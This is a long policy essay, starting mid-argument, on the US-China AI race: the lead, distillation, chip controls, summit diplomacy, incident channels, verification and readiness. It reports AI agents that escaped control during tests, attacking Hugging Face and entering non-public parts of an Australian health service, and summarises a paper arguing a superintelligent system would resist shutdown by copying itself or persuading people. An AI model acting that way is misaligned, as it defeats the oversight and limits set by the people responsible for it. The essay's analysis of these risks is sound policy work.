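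Slowing down gradually does not avoid the problem if China keeps its pace. The table starts from a seven-month US lead and shows how much the slowdown would have delayed the United States in reaching a given level of capability by the time China caught up. The speeds are illustrative.

| American speed | Chinese speed | Time until China catches up | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 7 months | 7 months |
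| Half | Full | 14 months | 7 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 28 months | 14 months |
| Half | Half | Never | 6 months for every year |

Chinese AI developers depend partly on American ones. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks Chinese developers close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. This would explain why the measured gap is closer to seven months.

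If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the same point to argue for starting with domestic rules. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a sizeable part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it restricted computing power or automated research. If 16 times the computing power gives American laboratories a 13-month advantage, each doubling adds a little over three months, so they could give up half their computing power and keep three-quarters of that advantage.

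Copying helps a follower only until it catches up. If American development stopped altogether, Chinese laboratories could keep learning from American models already on sale, and their pace might not drop much until they had matched those models. The argument for a unilateral American slowdown depends heavily on how fast they would progress after that, which nobody knows.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would let companies keep building models but require six more months of testing before each release. If copying saves Chinese laboratories about six months, this should leave the balance roughly unchanged. The delay would give society more time to prepare for misuse, but it would do less about loss of control inside the companies, since the attack on Hugging Face came from a test rather than a product.

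Amodei also proposes lengthening the United States' lead over China. Kumari reports that he expects tighter chip controls and better security to widen it over the next three to five years, but he estimated that the dangerous swarm was only 6 to 12 months away. If he is right about both, the first slowdown has to use up some of the lead the United States already has or rely on an agreement with China.

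### Copying, theft and smuggled chips

The size of the lead also depends on how much rivals can copy from the leading country's models. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed 16 million exchanges in which Chinese companies had harvested its models' answers. ChinaTalk describes a later campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges and concentrated on software engineering and long tasks.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the defence held, it could add months to the lead without reducing China's supply of chips. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round it, and a grey market resells access to its models. Programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research, is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the code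 a model writes and the steps it takes.

Theft would be much worse than distillation because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, gets the whole model at once. A company that holds back a finished model for six months of safety tests also gives spies six more months to steal it, so how much a lead helps safety depends on how well the company protects the model.

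An American company that published its best model's weights would give away the country's lead. When Chinese companies publish theirs, the lead stays the same but protects people less. Kumari, citing Fortune, reports that Chinese open models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face last year. If those models trail the frontier by seven months, anyone can download a dangerous capability about seven months after an American company first builds it, however carefully that company guards its own version. The lead therefore mainly gives people time to prepare before criminals and terrorists can get the same capability.

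Extra chips reduce the lead more slowly. NDTV reports that Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in South-East Asian data centres, and that the Trump administration has held back from harsher action against smuggling in the region. The 16-to-1 estimate already counts chips rented abroad. If China doubled its computing power by any route, the United States would, by the same arithmetic, lose about three months of its 13-month lead.

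### Whether a lead makes anyone safer

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the main reason to race for superintelligence, the belief that it would bring a decisive military advantage, also makes racing self-defeating. The advantage would be decisive only if military power jumped too suddenly for rivals to keep up and the system could overcome nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. The racing state could avoid that danger only if its rival did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or believed it could still win.

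A rival's best reason not to attack the leading country's project is the belief that it can still win, since a project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay secret and both governments have heard of superintelligence. The rival can only keep believing this if the race is close, so a lead long enough to give one country time for safety would remove that reason to wait. A close race reduces the incentive to attack but leaves hardly any time to test. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal is meant to solve this problem, but the losing country would have to accept a promise that it could never enforce.

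Even a state that avoided war would have to keep control of the system. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that owned it, and the sudden growth that made it decisive would make it hard to control. If the state did keep control, whoever ran the system would have unprecedented power at home. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive a project carried out quickly and in secret.

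Their argument is strongest against a dash for superintelligence. They say a country can keep a general technological advantage without one, and Amodei's combination of slower development and chip controls lies between the two. But his earlier writing makes it harder for China to see the difference. They quote him calling for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

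A supporter of the lead can escape the trap by denying that the military advantage would be decisive, but that also makes a Chinese lead less frightening. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why, if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh those factors, we should assume the United States would still control it.

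*The Manhattan Trap* is less convincing about the remedy. It argues that governments could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But the leading companies now sell the same kind of models they use to speed up their own research, so inspectors would have trouble telling the two apart.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing by two priorities: a country avoids anything that would slow its own development, and it tries to slow its competitors. Amodei's proposal rejects half of this and keeps the other half. They list five routes to catastrophe that racing could make more likely:

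- misaligned AI takes over;
- people who control a well-aligned system use it to dominate everyone else;
- a state starts a preventive war;
- repeated disruptions wear society down until it collapses;
- humans gradually hand over power to systems that each do as they are told.

These routes rest on different assumptions, so ruling out one does little to rule out the others. If there were five independent risks of 5 percent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23 percent. The extra time from a lead would help most against misaligned AI. It would not stop the owners of a well-aligned system from abusing it, and the lead itself could make a preventive war more likely.

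Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubt that a winner could dominate its rivals also makes falling behind less frightening, because the losers might catch up.

The same two philosophers returned to the subject with Matthew Rendall in October 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a racing country faces three risks: its rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of AI. At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race.

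The paper argues that operators could not count on being able to switch off a superintelligent system. Almost any goal would give the system a reason to stay on, and it might copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of stopping it. Competing states would also favour AI that was good at gaining power for them. Loss of control would endanger the leading state as much as everyone else.

A longer lead lowers the first of these dangers and may raise the second. Its effect on the third depends on whether the leader slows down, because a two-year lead doesn't help a country that still builds uncontrollable AI.

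### The dispute over chip exports

The disagreement over whether to pursue a national lead or stability affects decisions about export controls. These controls may preserve time for safety work, or they may reduce the trust that an agreement with China would need.

In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *2028* argued that tighter controls would help avoid a neck-and-neck race. Amodei told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that companies could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026).

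The strongest evidence on this side is the American advantage in computing power. Export controls do not explain all of it, because American companies also have far more money to spend. The gap between American and Chinese models is also a poor measure of whether the controls work, because a supporter can treat a narrow gap as a reason for tighter controls and a wide one as proof of success. After DeepSeek came close to American models in some respects in January 2025, Amodei argued that controls had become even more important, while critics can point out, as NDTV does, that China has kept narrowing the gap despite them. Data on how often Chinese laboratories have delayed or shrunk training runs because they lacked chips would be more informative.

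Export controls also burden allies. The Cairo Review says that the first large package of controls forced Japan and the Netherlands into the contest, and that both still resist parts of it. China can also retaliate. It supplies rare earths for American weapons and many components for American data centres, and in 2025 it promised to keep supplying the rare earths in return for lower tariffs. If tighter controls ended that truce, shortages could slow American AI and shrink the lead.

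The evidence that controls destroy trust is weaker. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that the state-backed newspaper called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold China back. The editorial shows how Beijing wanted people to see the proposal, but not which agreements Beijing would refuse. Later that month, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI while American controls remained in force. But those controls were looser than the ones Amodei wants, so the talks do not show that diplomacy would survive a stricter policy.

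Trust matters more for some agreements than for others. Kumari describes a range of options in Amodei's essay, from a ban on certain dangerous uses, through shared tests and a global standards body, to a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. He thinks any agreement needs either strong verification or terms narrow enough that cheating would not bring an overwhelming military advantage. Two governments could make such a narrow agreement while still fighting over chips.

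Amodei expects a broad limit on the pace of AI to be much harder to achieve, because the temptation to cheat would be enormous. Chip controls add to the difficulty, because China would have to stop while it was behind and unable to buy the chips it needs to catch up. Washington could offer to relax the controls in exchange for limits it could verify, but not if it had promised to keep them whatever happens. In the race models, controls that raise enmity in proportion to the lead would leave safety no better than before.

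### Whether anyone would spend the lead

A national lead does not oblige a country to be careful. President Trump has so far treated the American lead as a reason to keep going. Companies have their own reasons for wanting a national lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Curbs on Chinese chips and distillation would protect Anthropic's sales as well as the public. This commercial interest is a good reason not to leave the decision to Amodei, although it does not make him wrong.

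A government could provide better evidence by setting a rule in advance. For instance, while the lead exceeded six months, a model that failed certain tests would be held for up to three months for repairs. Outsiders could then check whether testing took longer when the lead grew and whether developers slowed down before an accident, which the pauses of 2026 did not show.

Release dates alone would not show whether a company is using its lead for safety. A company that keeps a finished model to itself for several months may be testing the model's safety, which uses up the lead, or using the model to build the next one, which extends it. Evaluators working inside the company could tell which. Amodei says in the November essay that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and that it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.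 Independent records of what it gave up, and when, would make that claim much stronger.

If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would be using only its own lead over its competitors. Another American developer could take its place, and the country as a whole would not slow down. Amodei now proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. If Congress passed such a binding limit while China was still behind, the United States would for the first time be using its national lead to improve safety.

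## What diplomacy between the rivals has delivered

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the dangers of AI. Since then, China and the United States have twice declared that humans should control decisions about weapons, started a dialogue on AI and promised to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but neither has agreed to limit what its AI developers build.

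Their diplomacy tests two premises of the case for stability: that governments can improve relations on purpose, and that better relations make AI safer.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The talks opened in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. He also thought they found the danger of losing control of AI abstract because China was focused on using it in its economy. Daniel Remler, who took part for the State Department, doubts that the Chinese officials were as uninterested in AGI as they claimed.

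These explanations call for different remedies. Better relations might ease China's suspicion of American motives but would not persuade anyone that the danger is real.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi reached an understanding that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could still use AI in nuclear command, for example to detect an apparent attack and recommend a launch, as long as a person gave the order.

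Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found little interest. According to the Los Angeles Times, that changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, saw few major new deals and no change in the underlying competition.

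The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported in May that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI. His view supports the position of those who put a national lead first. But the United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks stalled.

Neither side trusted the other's motives as the next round of talks approached. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators claimed Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models. Bessent still met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that the two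 governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

Four days before Xi visited the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards during the visit. The two leaders agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, but not to any limits on AI itself.

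The two governments gave the dialogue different names and stressed different topics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the United States calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent wanted to discuss AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups, while a Chinese spokesman called for the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI.

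In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list these areas of work.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls again. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese version was more general. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying the two countries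 should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

The Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander could satisfy the American version by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. The Shenzhen statement covers far more military decisions than the Lima statement, but it is much harder to tell what would violate it.

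On the same day, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. The incident channel made no visible progress. After the meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore it. China's foreign ministry announced that they would draw up an action plan for strategic stability, but Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* found no details or timeline. The presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the most urgent topics were tariff cuts and a trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027.

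| Commitment | What the governments announced | What was publicly in place by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Humans keep control over the decision to use them | No inspections |
| AI dialogue (May and September 2026) | Talks on risks and benefits | Talks in New York in September, with another exchange due in November |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | A direct line for warnings of serious incidents | No named staff, threshold or procedure |
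| Military AI (November 2026) | Washington: a human involved in every major operation. Beijing: AI under human control | No definitions or checks |

The diplomacy of 2026 gives some support to the premise that governments can deliberately improve relations. Trump and Xi met three times, extended their trade truce and kept talking despite accusations of theft, new chip controls and a spying scandal at Nvidia. But much of this depends on the two presidents personally. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents.

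It is harder to tell whether better relations made AI safer. Talks failed in 2024 and made some progress in 2026, when the presidents were on warmer terms, which is consistent with better relations helping. But by then both governments had also seen Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. Thomas Greminger, who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. If he is right, another serious accident could advance AI diplomacy more than another friendly summit. There have been too few talks to separate the two causes, and nothing the governments have announced requires AI developers in either country to take more care.

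### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent during a test, and the agent breaks into a Shanghai hospital's network. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States and might assume the American government had ordered it. An incident channel is an agreed line of communication through which Washington could tell Beijing what had happened.

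Before the American government could call Beijing about a serious AI incident, it would have to learn of the incident itself. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Parts of such a system exist. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, New York's new law sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting. But the California reports go to the state's emergency services office, while the call to Beijing would have to come from a federal official.

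A reporting deadline also helps only once the company knows what its systems have done. The Hugging Face attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company instead, Beijing would have had nine days to reach its own conclusions. A useful channel would therefore have to carry questions as well as warnings, so that the victim's government could ask whether an attack was an accident before anyone had traced it.

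The two governments would also need a threshold for notification, and the specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different ones. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

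In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of a government health statistics service in Australia. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, while Chan's probably would not. A low threshold gives earlier warnings but might produce so many that officials stop taking them seriously. It also reveals more about what a country's laboratories are doing.

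Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and attacks using AI. A government that receives a warning cannot easily tell which kind it faces, because a state that launched an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. The warning would be more believable if it included something the receiver could check, such as the addresses the agent was using or a way to block it.

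That would take technical staff on both sides who could read the evidence within hours. Triolo suggests they could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. They would also have to protect secrets, and he thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well they do that. If American officials told China exactly which software flaw the agent had exploited, they would help the hospital but also show Chinese hackers how to break into American hospitals that used the same software. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

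Technical staff could handle most incidents, but Sisson thinks communication should quickly reach the two countries' leaders if an incident affects the command of nuclear weapons or similarly critical systems.

The governments would also need to agree on what happens after a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice or common understanding of how to respond, so one could misread a technical failure as an attack. Sun Chenghao, quoted by Lim and Kok, wants named contact points, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. He says the channel requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

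The channel would mainly reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding. It might also make AI development somewhat safer, because a company that had to report its accidents to the government would find them harder to hide. It would not slow AI development, and some observers doubt that the United States and China could agree on much more. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries can achieve together. He pointed out that China trails the United States in AI but is close enough to think it can catch up.

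### Safety agreements between enemies

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union made several narrow safety agreements that did not require them to trust each other or give up any weapons.

In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. When Khrushchev decided to withdraw the missiles, he had Moscow radio broadcast his reply because that was faster. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, which opened that August. It used teleprinters instead of telephones because written messages gave translators time and made a leader's tone harder to misread.

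The hotline proved useful during the Six-Day War of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

The accidents agreement of September 1971 resembles what an AI incident channel would need. Each country promised to keep improving its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each also promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war, and to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. An AI version could require a government to report a runaway agent and help stop it. The 1971 agreement had no inspectors, but neither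 side had much reason to cheat, because a country whose bomb had gone missing would want its rival to know that any explosion was not an attack.

The naval incidents agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. For years, American and Soviet warships had followed each other closely, sometimes colliding, and their crews had aimed guns and missile launchers at each other to practise attacks. The agreement banned these mock attacks and set rules for manoeuvring and signalling. It also committed the two navies to yearly meetings, where officers reviewed the past year's incidents in private. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the international security specialist Sean Lynn-Jones found that serious incidents became less frequent.

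The hotline is the best evidence that two countries don't need stable relations to agree on a narrow safety measure. The other two agreements came during détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s, so better relations may have helped. But the two sides signed the naval agreement only about two weeks after Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using. The officers kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended détente. None of these agreements stopped either side from building more weapons.

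China has been less willing than the Soviet Union was to keep crisis lines open when relations are bad. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In August 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take a call from the Pentagon.

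If Beijing treated an AI channel the same way, it could be cut off during the kind of crisis the two countries built it for. The September agreement also covered faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A promise to answer calls during disputes over Taiwan would do more for safety than a friendlier summit, and the governments could start testing it immediately with regular practice calls.

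### A ban without inspectors

An incident channel relies on each side's interest in containing its own accidents. A limit on AI development would require a government to give up something it might badly want, so each country would need a way to check that the other was complying.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows what can happen without such checks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, at the height of détente, and was one of its three depositary governments. The convention banned developing and producing biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

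Within about two years the Soviet leadership had set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that developed weapons under cover of making civilian medicines. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

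The Soviet biological weapons programme grew during the friendliest years of the Cold War, so good relations did not produce restraint, and they were not always necessary for it. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, during the Vietnam War and more than two years before the treaty, largely because his advisers thought the weapons added little to the country's nuclear arsenal. Many Soviet scientists did not believe him. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later said he had been sure the Americans were hiding a programme until he toured their old facilities in December 1991 and found nothing.

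This case weakens the claim that better relations lead to safer technology, but it also suggests that they might help by making inspections possible. If inspectors had been able to visit both countries' laboratories in the 1970s, the Americans might have discovered the Soviet programme and the Soviets might have learned that the Americans had stopped theirs. But two governments might not let each other's inspectors in until relations had already improved.

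The history of nuclear arms control suggests that whether rivals can agree on limits depends on how much access inspectors need. The 1972 limits on missile launchers relied mainly on satellites for verification, which could count silos without the other side's permission. Treaties that put inspectors on the other side's bases came only in the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev was already improving relations with the West.

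### What a limit on AI would need

AI is closer to biological weapons than to missile silos in how hard it is to monitor. Satellites can find a large data centre by its size, cooling equipment and power lines, but they can't show what its chips are doing.

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest that the United States and China verify their commitments by tracking the use of computing power. Governments are already moving towards similar definitions of the systems to watch. According to GCSP's July article, South Korea's rules and a Chinese technical framework both use a reference point of about 10²⁶ training operations, and an American draft bill proposes a comparable threshold. All three are domestic, and none gives another country the right to check compliance.

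The threshold is also easy to reach in a large data centre. An Nvidia H200, the best chip Washington allows China to buy, would perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40 percent of its top speed. At that rate, 30,000 chips would take a little over three months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 300,000 would take about ten days. A centre with 300,000 chips could serve customers for most of the year and still complete a forbidden training run between two inspections.

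Inspectors would therefore need to know how many advanced chips each country had, where they were and what they were being used for. Counting chips is the easiest part, because so few factories make the best ones, though smuggling and renting already make American records of Chinese supply unreliable. Finding out how the chips are used is much harder, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of AI agents to do research. To enforce a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, which Amodei has proposed, inspectors would need to tell whether chips were serving customers or running research agents.

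Researchers have suggested building the checks into the chips, so that each chip keeps a tamper-proof record of its work and shows inspectors only whether its owner has kept to the limit. This could protect commercial and military secrets better than letting foreign inspectors read a company's files, but both governments would have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden ways to track or control them, and China is unlikely to accept an American monitoring device without taking it apart. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Neither government has publicly agreed to use such a device or to admit inspectors.

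Even with reliable monitoring, the two governments would have to keep lowering the threshold for training computation, and they could disagree each time. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, then after three years a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would allow models as capable as those that take 8 × 10²⁶ operations to train today.

The case for stability is stronger for a limit on superintelligence than it was for the incident channel. Such a limit would probably require the two governments to open their most valuable data centres to each other, which they are unlikely to do while they are hostile. Better relations might make inspections possible, but evidence from the 1970s suggests they could not replace inspections.

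Some of the work could begin before relations improve much further. Brundage and Werner point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty, partly because the two sides disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In August 1988 Soviet scientists used their own instruments to measure an American test in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Comparing the results helped the governments agree on how to verify the limit, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

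The experiment took place during a thaw, so it doesn't prove that rivals on bad terms could do the same. But it committed neither country to a new limit, and it exposed only one test site in each. The United States and China could try something similar with AI by building a small data centre where each side's engineers run secret workloads and the other side's engineers try to tell training from ordinary use. Both governments would then learn which limits they could enforce.

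## Domestic readiness as the better hedge

American hospitals can keep backups and practise working on paper without any foreign government's permission, whereas an American inspector would need China's permission to enter a Chinese data centre. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's network, those precautions would help whether the agent belonged to a foreign army, a criminal gang or a Californian laboratory that had lost control of it, and they would help just as much if talks with China had collapsed.

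Readiness also works before anyone knows who or what caused a crisis. Jackson reports that uncertainty about the cause often hindered action in RAND's exercises simulating an AGI crisis. A power company can restore electricity without knowing who or what caused the outage. *Radical Optionality* makes a related case for building up governments' capacity now, because AI could transform society within ten years and nobody knows which benefits and dangers it will bring.

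Readiness does need consent at home. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour resilience but admit that governments have done little about it. Resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think veto points accumulated over decades have left the US government bad at such work. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because the president can often do it alone.

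### A latecomer with fewer accidents

Jackson counts five AI races: to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the global market for AI, to turn AI into military and intelligence power, and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety that ends in a large disaster. He argues that a country good at managing accidents would have an advantage in all of them.

He takes his view of accidents from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* explains why some systems fail however many safety devices they have. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways no designer foresaw, as when one fault starts a fire and another silences the alarm. If the system is also tightly coupled, its parts affect each other quickly and with little slack, so the damage spreads before operators understand it. AI agents add unpredictable behaviour to such systems and act faster than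 people can follow.

In 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Jackson cites estimates that the failure cost American firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion. The update had nothing to do with AI, but a misbehaving AI agent could spread through the same connections.

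Jackson argues that if such accidents become common, countries should compete on net benefit, meaning AI's gains minus the damage. He describes four possible futures between extreme abundance and human extinction. In two of them, he compares the first country to develop advanced AI with a latecomer whose accident costs are 5 percent lower, and the latecomer ends up ahead in both.

The table extends this comparison to all four futures, using illustrative numbers. Each country gains 10 units a year from AI, and the latecomer starts two years behind.

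| Jackson's scenario | Accidents | Leader's yearly cost | Leader's net gain | Latecomer's net gain | Latecomer moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant net benefit | Mostly small and local | 2 | 8 | 8.1 | After 162 years |
| Small net benefit | More frequent or larger | 9 | 1 | 1.45 | After 6.4 years |
| Small net cost | Often spread between firms and countries | 10.2 | −0.2 | 0.31 | At once |
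| Significant net cost | Close to catastrophic | 15 | −5 | −4.25 | At once |

A 5 percent advantage decides the contest only if accidents cancel out nearly all of AI's benefits. Jackson says that the incidents so far have done fairly little damage and have mostly hurt the organisations that caused them, which looks more like the top row.

In a milder world, the latecomer needs a much bigger advantage. Suppose, again as an illustration, that country A gains 10 units a year and loses 4 to incidents, while country B starts two years later, gains 10 and loses 1.5. Then t years after A starts, A has accumulated 6t and B 8.5(t − 2), so B's total passes A's after 6.8 years.

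Small changes to the example greatly change how long B takes to catch up. If B also loses one unit a year to A's accidents while waiting to start, it needs 7.6 years. If A loses only 2 units a year, B needs 34. If A's early start lets it gain 12.5 units a year, B never catches up.

Jackson's argument is weakest on that last possibility. He deliberately leaves out futures in which the first country gains a massive and lasting advantage, the futures that most worry people who want a national lead. He also has no data on whether some countries absorb AI accidents better than others. His argument is strongest if AI turns out to be very useful, accident-prone and fairly easy to copy, because a latecomer could learn from the leader's mistakes without repeating the leader's spending on development.

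### Rules for developers

Oversight acts earlier than the other parts of readiness because it can stop a developer from training or releasing a dangerous system. Several sets of rules now cover the most advanced models.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
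| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
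| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator and a board committee | None |

The accord is the weakest of these and the only one that US President Trump signed. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord does not name the evaluators, specify what they must test or put any agency in charge.

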